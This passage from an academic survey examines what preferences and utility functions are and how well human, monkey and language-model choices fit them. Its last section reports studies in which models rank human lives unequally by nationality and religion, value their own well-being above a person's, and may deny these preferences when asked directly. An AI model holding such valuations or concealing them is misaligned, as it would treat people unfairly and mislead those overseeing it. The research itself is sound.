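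A critic might say that the preference relation in an economic model corresponds to something real that is not a state of mind. Dietrich and List reply by appealing to functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Preferences motivate action, so anything that plays this role is a good candidate for a mental state.

But behaviourists dispute that the ranking in the model motivates anything. We constructed a utility function for the buyer of rice and beans from two purchases, and several other functions fitted them equally well. Its success in describing those purchases is no evidence that anything like it led her to make them. The comparison with electrons would be more persuasive if utility functions also predicted something other than choices. Dietrich and List's argument shows that economists can't dismiss mental states merely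 because they are unobservable, but it doesn't refute the behavioural view.

### Thoma's defence of the behavioural view

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that economists need to consider beliefs, but only when they describe an agent's options. According to Beck, Thoma sets two conditions. The description must fit what the agent believes about her possible actions and their consequences, provided those beliefs are consistent. It must also include any feature the agent perceives if her choice depends on whether she believes it is present. Sam therefore chose what he took to be avocado, and the dinner guest turned down the last apple. Preferences are still patterns of choice, but between options described in this way.

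*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) presents generality as the main attraction of the behavioural approach. People make some choices by habit or on impulse, and others out of duty or after long deliberation. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A behavioural theory can cover all these cases if the choices are consistent, without settling what caused them.

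Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be ordinary states of mind. Suppose a woman drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give her consistent preferences, we have to distinguish coffee before a meeting from coffee on a quiet day, and we may need to add whether she is late and whether there is enough left for her flatmate. But we explain her choices by simpler attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee. She can act on these without having compared the detailed options.

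### Replies from Beck and Hausman

Beck answers that a mental preference doesn't have to be a conscious comparison. A functionalist can say the woman's preference is the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings. If we had observed her only on quiet days, a utility function that always ranked coffee higher would have fitted her choices but been wrong about the mechanism. The point about consciousness is a good one, but the quiet-days example works only against someone who defines preferences by actual choices. Thoma includes hypothetical choices, so she can also say that the function is wrong, because it mispredicts what the woman would drink before a meeting.

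Beck also criticizes the rule for describing options. The obvious reason a feature changes someone's choice is that she cares about it, so Beck argues that an economist who looks for such features is in effect collecting information about her motives. This inference seems hasty, because we could find out that the number of apples matters to the dinner guest by changing it and watching what he does, without knowing whether he is polite or merely afraid of his host.

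But we would still have to know what he believes about the apples. Hausman argues that we can infer people's beliefs from their choices only if we make assumptions about their preferences. Thoma can avoid this inference by using other evidence, such as what people tell us. She can then keep the claim that preferences are patterns of choice, but she has to give up the rule that choices are the only evidence.

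Another dispute is whether preferences can explain choices if they are only patterns of choice. Economists often say that preferences cause choices, but a pattern can't cause the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that explanations can work by unifying facts instead of identifying causes. A single utility function that fits a hundred purchases seems to explain something in this sense, but we can't tell from it what we would have to change to make the buyer act differently.

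Some philosophers have suggested that behavioural preferences can be causes, on the view that X causes Y if changing X alone would change Y. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea, and a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea, as independence requires. If she had chosen tea, she would presumably have chosen the coin toss for tea as well, so her first choice may appear to cause the second. Beck objects that the test requires changing only the first choice. If someone guided her hand to the tea, whatever makes her choose coffee would be unchanged, and she would still pick the coin toss for coffee. To change both choices, we would have to change something that underlies them.

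This objection succeeds, although the choices could come from a habit rather than an evaluation. Behaviourists can also say that circumstances cause choices, and that preferences describe how people respond to those circumstances. Beck answers with an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and regrets that there will be no fair, while Vince hates fairs. A behaviourist can say that Tony would give if he expected others to, and that Vince would not. But on the behavioural view, it isn't obvious why Tony's regret should be evidence that he would give, before anyone has seen his behaviour change.

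Hausman's reply to Thoma concentrates on the coffee and tea example. He accepts that ordinary preferences are not very detailed and that treating them as independent of context is an idealization. He says the idealization is harmless if we include the details that matter for the question at hand, such as whether there is a meeting. He adds that the behavioural view has the same problem. We see the woman drink coffee one day and tea the next, and even after many observations, she may surprise us by choosing tea because she has a sore throat.

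Hausman also denies that hypothetical choices can save the behavioural view. When we say what someone would choose if she believed certain options were available, we attribute a disposition to her now, and he thinks a disposition that depends on belief in this way is already a mental preference.

Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, agrees that the idealizations can be justified. But she sees no guarantee that the level of detail at which someone's choices are consistent is also one at which it makes sense to attribute mental preferences to that person. She thinks economists should choose whatever level fits the choices, then ask which states of mind best explain the pattern. She expects these to be mostly attitudes to particular features of an option, not evaluations of the whole.

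Thoma and Hausman both accept that states of mind help to explain choices, so much of their remaining disagreement is about what to call a preference. Thoma's usage works well for predicting what people will buy, but an economist who adopts it needs a separate argument to treat the resulting utility function as a description of a person's mind or of what is good for that person.

Guala has proposed a third position, in which preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different agents. On this view, committees, animals and robots can have preferences even if they have nothing like human psychology. Hausman finds the argument compelling and accepts that his own account applies only to human preferences.

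### Utility and the brain

If a utility function merely summarizes choices, we have no particular reason to expect anything in the brain to follow it. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, looked for a brain signal that does in two monkeys. They first measured each monkey's vNM utility for amounts of juice, setting the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and of 1.2 ml at 1. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml, so 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.5. Further gambles between 0.1 and 0.76 ml, and between 0.76 and 1.2 ml, gave the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and so on.

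The resulting curves were S-shaped, steepest in the middle and flatter at both ends. They also predicted how the monkeys valued 12 new gambles.

The researchers then recorded 83 dopamine neurons in a task without choices. These neurons respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. On each trial, the monkey saw a sign for one of three gambles, each with two equally likely amounts of juice: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, or 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The larger amount was always 0.15 ml above the gamble's average, but this extra juice added the most utility in the middle gamble, where the utility curve was steepest. The neurons responded about twice as strongly to the larger amount in that gamble as in the other two. In another 37 neurons, the average response to unexpected juice rose with the amount along nearly the same curve as utility, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 in the two monkeys.

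Dietrich and List's argument lacked this sort of evidence. A function derived from the monkeys' choices predicted their brain activity when they were not choosing. The result also suggests that the monkeys were more like Clara than David. If the curve had reflected only their attitude to risk, we would not expect their neurons' responses to follow it when juice arrived without a gamble. But this doesn't show how much satisfaction the monkeys felt, because researchers understand these dopamine responses mainly as signals for learning.

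The experiment has other limits. The monkeys had practised each gamble more than 10,000 times, and all the gambles used to measure the main curves had even chances. Across the recorded neurons, responses to worse-than-expected outcomes had no significant relation to utility, perhaps because these neurons already fire slowly and have little room to slow down. Stauffer and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings, which are correlations, cannot show that dopamine neurons are the original source of utility in the brain.

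Later experiments tested the vNM axioms more directly. In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021) found that monkeys' choices satisfied continuity. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) studied neurons in the amygdala, a brain region involved in valuing rewards. They found the probability of reward at which a monkey was indifferent between a gamble and a fixed option, and compared it with the probability at which a neuron responded equally to both.

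In 32 neurons, these two probabilities were correlated across many pairs of options. Grabenhorst and colleagues calculated the overall match only for neurons with a significant correlation, so it looks closer than it would across all the neurons. In a separate task without choices, most neurons that responded to the reward's size or probability responded to only one of them, so the amygdala may combine the two mainly when the animal has to decide.

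The evidence is less favourable to independence. *Risky choice* attributes monkeys' violations of that axiom to probability weighting, meaning that they do not treat probabilities in proportion to their size. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) found that the two species made comparable risky choices. Neurons can therefore carry a value signal that guides decisions but is not a vNM utility.

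Failing to find such a signal would not refute mentalism, because functionalists allow the same preference to have different physical causes in different agents. Finding one does not settle Thoma's objection either. The monkeys were comparing amounts and probabilities of juice, simple features of the kind she expects mental attitudes to be about. She doubts that a person also has a mental ranking of every detailed option that a consistent utility function would have to cover.

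## How well human choices fit the three notions

Whatever preferences are, each kind of utility function fits a person only if her choices meet certain conditions, so some patterns of choice would show that it doesn't fit. An ordinal utility function cannot fit someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A vNM function cannot fit someone whose choice between two lotteries changes when we mix both with the same third one. A revealed-preference utility function cannot fit a list of purchases that violates GARP.

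People also give different answers when asked the same question twice, so a single inconsistency may be a slip. Much of the dispute over the evidence is about how to tell slips from preferences.

### Cycles in choice

The best-known evidence of cycles comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, each with a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before. In 2007 dollars, they ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when they compared the first gamble with the last. He screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to do this, and showed them each of the ten pairs 20 times. He reported cycles in their majority choices,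 meaning that a person picked A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that the choices a person makes most often between pairs of options can form a cycle even if the person never has cyclical preferences. In their example, a professor always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. She ranks them A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Every ranking is transitive, but over the term she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

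They propose a test that allows for such changes. If someone's rankings vary but are always transitive, the rate at which she picks A over C must be at least her rate for A over B plus her rate for B over C, minus 100%. The same limit applies to a group of people with different fixed rankings. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied limits of this kind to Tversky's data, only one of his eight participants broke them by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. One student broke the limits significantly, in two of the sets.

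This defence keeps preferences transitive by allowing the ranking to change over time. The professor has a reason to change hers, and a utility function that included the day of the week would fit all her choices. It is less clear why someone would keep changing her ranking of the same five gambles within one session. If she does, no single ordinal utility function describes her strict preferences throughout the session, even though they are never cyclical at any one time.

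*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish cyclic preferences from noise in people's choices. People usually decide more slowly and make more mistakes when their preference is weak, so mistakes tend to be slow. Suppose we count only the choices a person made within some time limit. If she picked A at least as often as B under every limit, and more often under some, we can infer that she prefers A. This inference assumes that the noise averages out to zero, but it doesn't require the noise to have any particular distribution.

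They applied the method to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 participants. It could not identify the preference in every comparison. Among the sequences of gambles for which it identified every preference, an average of 19% formed cycles in the first experiment and 14% in the second.

One participant chose between pairs of three gambles: a 35% chance of $450, a 38% chance of $425 and a 41% chance of $400, in play money, with each dollar worth one real cent. The participant picked the 41% chance over the 38% chance in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance over the 35% chance in 90%. Someone whose ranking changed between trials but was always transitive would then pick the 41% chance over the 35% chance at least 55% of the time. The participant did so only 40% of the time, so the majority choices formed a cycle. With about 20 trials per pair, the frequencies alone could be due to chance,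 but the response times supported all three preferences in the cycle.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain such cases. That conclusion holds only if strength of preference determines how long a choice between two given options takes. Someone who sometimes compares prizes and sometimes compares chances may need longer for one comparison than the other. These experiments are still better evidence of cycles than Tversky's, but they also suggest that cycles are the exception, since more than 80% of the sequences the method could settle were transitive.

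### Choosing and pricing

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a different kind of inconsistency. In a typical pair of bets from this research, the safe bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1, while the long shot has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Both have an expected value of about $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

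Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If each price is the amount she considers exactly as good as the bet, her preferences form a cycle. She is indifferent between the long shot and $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and is indifferent between $3.50 and the safe bet, which she prefers to the long shot.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that people were answering carelessly because nothing was at stake, so in 1979 they compared participants who played for real money with others who did not. Incentives did not remove the effect. Among people who had chosen the safe bet, about 70% of those playing for real money then priced the long shot higher, compared with about 56% of the others.

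Later critics questioned whether people are indifferent between a bet and the price they state for it. To reward honest pricing, experimenters usually draw a random offer and buy the bet if the offer is at least the stated price. Stating a price therefore amounts to choosing a complicated lottery, and Charles Holt, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in the 1980s that stating one's true price is optimal only for someone who satisfies axioms such as independence. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used a design that avoided this problem. They attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to cycles, and most of the rest to people overpricing long shots.

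Most reversals are therefore weak evidence against transitivity, but they create another problem for ordinal utility. A ranking based on choices and a ranking based on prices may each be transitive and still disagree, and an economist then has to decide which one, if either, reflects the person's preferences.

### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais's challenge to independence used prizes of hundreds of millions of francs. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky tested a version with smaller sums, in Israeli pounds. We can describe their version as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

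| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| B | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| C | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

Of 72 people, 82% chose A over B, and 83% chose D over C, so most of them must have made both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, choosing A implies that

u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400),

and subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides gives 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500). Choosing D over C implies that 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400), which is the opposite. No utility function fits both choices, however much the person dislikes risk.

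The table shows why this violates independence. A and B pay the same on tickets 35–100, and so do C and D. On tickets 1–34, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Changing what tickets 35–100 pay from 2,400 to nothing should therefore not affect the choice. It does for most people, because A is certain, whereas C and D both probably pay nothing.

A second pair of questions, also based on Allais's work, shows the common-ratio effect. Of 95 people, 80% preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances were divided by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning 4,000 has a utility of 1, the first preference implies that the utility of winning 3,000 is greater than 0.8, and the second implies that it is less than 0.8.

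### How common the violations are

Some of this change could be noise. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the same amount of noise will reverse more choices. If everyone had the same utility function, then under the Bradley–Terry formula an 80% share for the sure 3,000 would imply a gap of 1.39 in expected utility. A quarter of that gap predicts that 59% would still favour the 3,000 in the second question, but only 35% did. A population with varied tastes might fit better, so this calculation doesn't rule out noise as the full explanation. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues analysed new experimental data with a method that makes fewer assumptions about noise. They found a systematic preference for both of Allais's patterns that noise could not explain.

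How often the effect appears also depends heavily on the design of the experiment. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reanalysed 14,909 observations from 143 designs in 39 articles. The effect was more likely when experimenters scaled the chances down by a large factor and when the middle prize was close to the top one. Kahneman and Tversky's question had a middle prize worth three-quarters of the top one. Its sums were also hypothetical and large, since 3,000 pounds was then about a month's income for an Israeli family.

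Other designs produce the opposite pattern. According to *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, people often choose the riskier option in the original question and the one with the better chance of winning in the scaled-down question if the probabilities are scaled down by a smaller factor. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko report that Allais's other pattern, with the tickets, is also likely to reverse if the risky lottery splits its probability equally between the best and worst outcomes.

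The opposite patterns also violate independence, so these findings don't support expected utility theory. They are more of a problem for the view that a general attraction to certainty explains the violations, because that attraction would not lead people to prefer the gamble when one option is certain and the safer bet when neither is.

*The Persistence of Common-Ratio Effects in Multiple-Play Decisions* found that the common-ratio effect was smaller on average, but did not disappear, when people chose between gambles they would play many times. Prompting people to think about the long run made no significant difference. These results bear on the possible objection that choices about a single gamble are an unfair test because averages matter only in the long run.

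### Different questions, different utilities

The common-ratio choices also show why a person's vNM utilities are hard to measure. Two economists could both apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's method correctly and get conflicting results. One who asked only the first question would conclude that 3,000 had a utility above 0.8, and one who asked only the second would conclude that it was below 0.8.

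The conflict is more obvious if we build a whole scale. Suppose someone values each extra pound equally, but treats a 50% chance as if it were 40% and a 10% chance as if it were 20%. Let the utility of £0 be 0 and the utility of £100 be 1.

1. She is indifferent between a 50% chance of £100 and £40 for certain, so £40 gets a utility of 0.5.
2. She is indifferent between a 50% chance of £40 and £16 for certain, so £16 gets a utility of 0.25.
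3. She is indifferent between a 10% chance of £100 and £20 for certain, so £20 gets a utility of 0.1.

The numbers falsely imply that she prefers £16 to £20. Each question would have been a valid way to measure her utility if she had satisfied the axioms.

In 1984 Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville showed that the utility function they measured for a person depended on the probabilities in the questions. A year later, John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker compared two standard methods of measuring utility. In one, people name the sure sum they consider as good as a given gamble. In the other, they name the chance of winning that would make a gamble as good as a given sure sum. When the researchers used people's answers to one type of question to set up the other, many people's second answers did not match the original figures.

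Tversky and Kahneman (1992) reported a "general agreement" that expected utility theory does not adequately describe individual choice. In their prospect theory, people evaluate gains and losses instead of total wealth, and give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones, as in the example. An economist can measure this probability weighting separately and correct the utilities for it. But the corrected numbers are no longer vNM utilities, because their probability-weighted average does not rank lotteries as the person does.

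### Choices from budgets

Tests of GARP need no assumption about how people weigh probabilities. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest of the well-known experiments, which used a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, 1,182 adults divided points between a blue account and a red one. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. The exchange rate between blue and red points changed from round to round, so each round offered a new budget at new prices. The researchers paid each person for one round, at four points to the euro.

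Choi and colleagues report that only 22.8% of participants satisfied GARP exactly. The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's violations, and 45% of people scored above 0.95. They also simulated 25,000 people who picked points on the budget lines at random. All of the simulated people violated GARP, and their average score was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. Most people were therefore inconsistent, but much less so than random choosers.

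In an earlier version of the experiment, with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average score was 0.954, although that version used 50 rounds and so gave people more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, Choi and colleagues found higher scores among people who were younger, richer or better educated. The largest of these differences, between young and old, was about five percentage points.

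Someone can satisfy GARP perfectly and still choose badly. If she puts every point in the blue account, she passes because her choices maximize the number of blue points. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so when blue points are expensive she could get a better gamble by switching to red. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the colours swapped, and tested the combined data. Someone who cares only about the prizes and their chances should score as well on this test as on the original, but the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Since any expected-utility maximizer who knows the odds would treat the two colours alike, people's choices fit vNM utility less well than they fit a ranking without that restriction.

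Households also tended to be wealthier when the person in charge of their finances chose more consistently in the experiment. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, a consistency score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more wealth. Controlling for past income as well barely changed this association. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions. But this is a correlation, and people who are careful with money may also take more care over an online experiment.

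Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analyse an experiment with three goods and 50 budgets, in which only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP and the average index was 0.870. They also show that assuming utility maximization can help predict the choices of people who violate it. They further trained Chronos-2, an AI model that forecasts how quantities change over time, on 40,000 artificial buyers whose purchases all satisfied GARP. This reduced its errors in predicting the real participants' choices by 31% for one round ahead and by 17–18% for five to fifteen rounds. Some of this gain may come from learning that buyers spend their whole budget and respond to prices, which the model could also have learned from somewhat inconsistent buyers.

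Aguiar and Kashaev cite evidence that the efficiency index is very sensitive to how researchers design the test. Comparing average scores between experiments is therefore risky, and less informative than comparing participants with random choosers in the same experiment.

### Practice

Many economists expect people to become more consistent as they get used to a task. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested this with 308 people in Britain and Germany. They showed participants 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each, without feedback. Participants could avoid or put off a choice at a small expected cost, so they did not have to act as if their preferences were complete.

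In the last round, the choices of 57.5% of participants fitted a strict ranking, and those of 40% fitted expected utility. Both figures were nearly double those in the first round. Across all 75 decisions, the choices of about a quarter of participants fitted an ordinal utility function, and those of about a fifth fitted expected utility, if we allow for indifference between some lotteries. Participants rarely avoided choosing, and did so mainly when the menu was difficult.

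Practice without feedback therefore makes people more consistent, and experiments that ask each question once probably exaggerate how inconsistent people are. But the choices of 60% of participants still did not fit expected utility at the end. Dohmen and Gerasimou also tested independence with less extreme prizes and probabilities than Allais used, so their results don't show that practice would remove his pattern. Nor does growing consistency prove that people were discovering preferences they already had. Choi and colleagues point out that people may make consistent budget choices because they have adopted a simple rule to cope with a complex problem, and the ranking this reveals may not be their true one.

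### The axioms as advice

Defenders of expected utility can accept all this evidence if they treat the axioms as a guide to choosing well instead of a description of what people do. They can then regard violations as mistakes, which are no more reason to revise the axioms than errors in arithmetic are to revise arithmetic. Savage took this position after Allais tested him with a similar pair of choices and he violated his own theory. He laid out the prizes ticket by ticket, as in the table above, saw that the two questions differed only in tickets that could not affect the comparison, and decided that one of his choices had been a mistake.

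This comparison is persuasive only if people agree on reflection that they made an error. The evidence is mixed. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave participants written arguments for Allais's view and for Savage's, and many continued to side with Allais. In 2022 Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported that most of their participants endorsed axioms such as independence when these were stated as rules. When participants learned that their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices more often than they gave up the rule. Some violations of independence are therefore mistakes by the person's own standards, while others seem to express a considered view that certainty matters.

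Treating the axioms as advice also weakens the link between utility numbers and choices. A person may prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. She can satisfy independence by reversing either preference, and the axioms don't determine which. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and 4,000 has a utility of 1, the utility of 3,000 is below 0.8 if she reverses the first preference and above 0.8 if she reverses the second.

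## How well the choices of language models fit

Researchers can give language models the same tests they give people, and can ask them thousands of questions at little cost. But a model usually neither gains nor loses anything from its answers, so most of these tests record stated preferences, which may not match how the model behaves when it is doing a task.

### A ranking of 500 outcomes

The best-known test is in *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

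There are 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm chose which ones to ask about, favouring pairs that seemed close in value or whose outcomes had appeared in few questions. The researchers then fitted Thurstone's model, which estimates utility gaps from choice rates, and let the amount of noise differ between outcomes.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Cycles were also rarer in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% we would expect from random answers.

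The result on cycles needs only ordinal utility. It is good evidence that large models rank very different outcomes in a stable order, but weaker evidence about outcomes of similar value, because most triples from such a varied list are easy to order. For example, a model that reliably prefers less poverty to a kayak, and a kayak to an asteroid strike, would form a cycle only if it also preferred the asteroid strike to less poverty.

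Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. They trained a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity while it processed a description of that outcome, and the formula predicted utilities more accurately in larger models. As with the monkeys' neurons, this suggests that the ranking is more than a pattern in the answers. But such a formula can pick up information that the model never uses to choose.

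### What a forced choice leaves out

Larger models were also more decisive, in that they more often picked the same outcome every time, whichever order the options came in. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as the models' preferences becoming more complete. But a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" gets an answer whether or not the model's preferences are complete. A model with a preferential gap could look perfectly decisive by settling every such question with an arbitrary rule.

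On close comparisons, some models' answers depended on the order of the options. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50% choice rate, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted other choices much better.

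A model with a preferential gap might also default to one letter. The small-improvement test could distinguish a gap from indifference. If a model answers "A" whichever order a horse and a kayak appear in, researchers could add $10 to the horse and see whether the model then picks the horse in both orders. The better fit from averaging doesn't rule out a gap, because Thurstone's model cannot represent one. Researchers could also let models decline to choose, as Dohmen and Gerasimou did with people.

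### The expected-utility test

To test attitudes to risk, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated a utility for each lottery from the model's choices, as if it were one more outcome, and compared this with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The average difference between the two was smaller in more capable models, even when models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to an average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

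This result needs vNM utility, but the numbers come from Thurstone's formula, which scales them by the noise in the model's choices. The test therefore jointly checks whether the model satisfies independence and whether the noise happens to produce the vNM scale.

An agent can satisfy every vNM axiom and still fail the test. In the earlier example, the dinner had a utility of 0.4, nothing had 0, and a 50% chance of the dinner had 0.2. Suppose the agent's choices are noisier among less attractive options, so that the formula returns the squares of these numbers, 0.16 for the dinner and 0.04 for the 50% chance of it. The 50% chance should get half of 0.16 under the test, which is 0.08, so the result counts as an error even though the agent's preferences satisfy independence.

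If the number fitted to each lottery exactly equalled the probability-weighted average of the numbers fitted to its outcomes, and the model always preferred the lottery with the higher number, it would rank lotteries by expected utility and so satisfy independence. A small average error is less conclusive, because the model could still violate independence systematically for particular lotteries, as Allais found people do.

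*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) avoids the problem of scale by testing the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence one at a time. According to Andrews, it found widespread violations, but models that reasoned more before answering complied substantially better.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed numbers in *Utility Engineering* compare human lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities for different numbers of people from each group, and fitted the curve

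U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of people, and a and b are constants for the group. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of numbers at which their utilities are equal. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives equalled one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life. GPT-4o also placed its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when someone asks about them directly.

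Defining an exchange rate requires only ordinal utility, because the rate describes a point of indifference, like the marginal rate of substitution between rice and beans. The curve is an additional assumption, and it matters most when the point of indifference lies between or beyond the numbers in the questions.

The rate also depends on how strongly the model responds to numbers. Suppose a is 0.5 for both groups, and saving some number of Japanese people has a utility 1.15 higher than saving the same number of Americans. The utilities are equal when 0.5 × ln(ratio) = 1.15, which gives a ratio of about 10. If a were 1, the same gap would give a ratio of about 3. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities or from a weak response to the number of people saved.

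Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that newer models also distinguish between nationalities. In each outcome ranked, people from a named country are saved from terminal illness. For all seven models, the top three outcomes each saved 60 people from a country in Africa or Asia. The bottom three each saved one person, often from Russia, Saudi Arabia or a rich Western country. This may be a preference between nationalities, but a model could also produce such a ranking by assuming that patients in poorer countries would be less likely to get treatment otherwise, in which case the options would differ in more than nationality.

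### New wording and new contexts

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on superficial features of the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and placed long software-engineering records before the question. Each time, the new utilities correlated strongly with the originals. However, even when the correlation across many outcomes is high, outcomes close in value can swap places in the ranking.

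Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, repeated forced choices of this kind with systematic variations and concluded that earlier work may have overstated how coherent models are. Models with time to reason were less incoherent than models with reasoning turned off.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context. We could restore a single ranking by making the context part of each option, as we did for the professor whose ranking of meeting places depended on the day. But an exchange rate would then describe the model in a particular context, whereas Mazeika and colleagues present the rates as properties of the model.

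Moral dilemmas produce less orderly choices than the list of 500 outcomes. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether a single ranking of moral principles fits all of a model's choices in a set of short stories. Five models each faced 12 sets, which varied in the severity of the cases and the order of presentation. A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets. Only 8 of them also met a stricter requirement, that the model make each choice at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and 6 meeting the stricter requirement. These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in the earlier study, because one inconsistent comparison can stop a whole set from fitting a ranking, and conflicting moral principles are probably harder to rank than many of the outcomes in that study.

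### Preferred outcomes as rewards

A model's ranking matters more if it predicts what the model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But the model is still stating which outcome it favours, as it does in the forced choices. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the prospect of a favoured outcome makes a model work better.

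The researchers first fitted utilities for each of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were policies and lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the comparisons that the researchers had held back from the fitting. The outcomes about lives also differ in how many are saved, so a simple preference for saving more explains many of those choices. For policies, where no such rule is available, the figure was 92.1%.

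Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged the pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

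Zhou and Ackerman also ran comparisons to check that the judges could detect better work. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first prompt in each pair, leaving out ties.

| Prompts compared | Wins for the first |
|---|---|
| Favoured outcome or disfavoured outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

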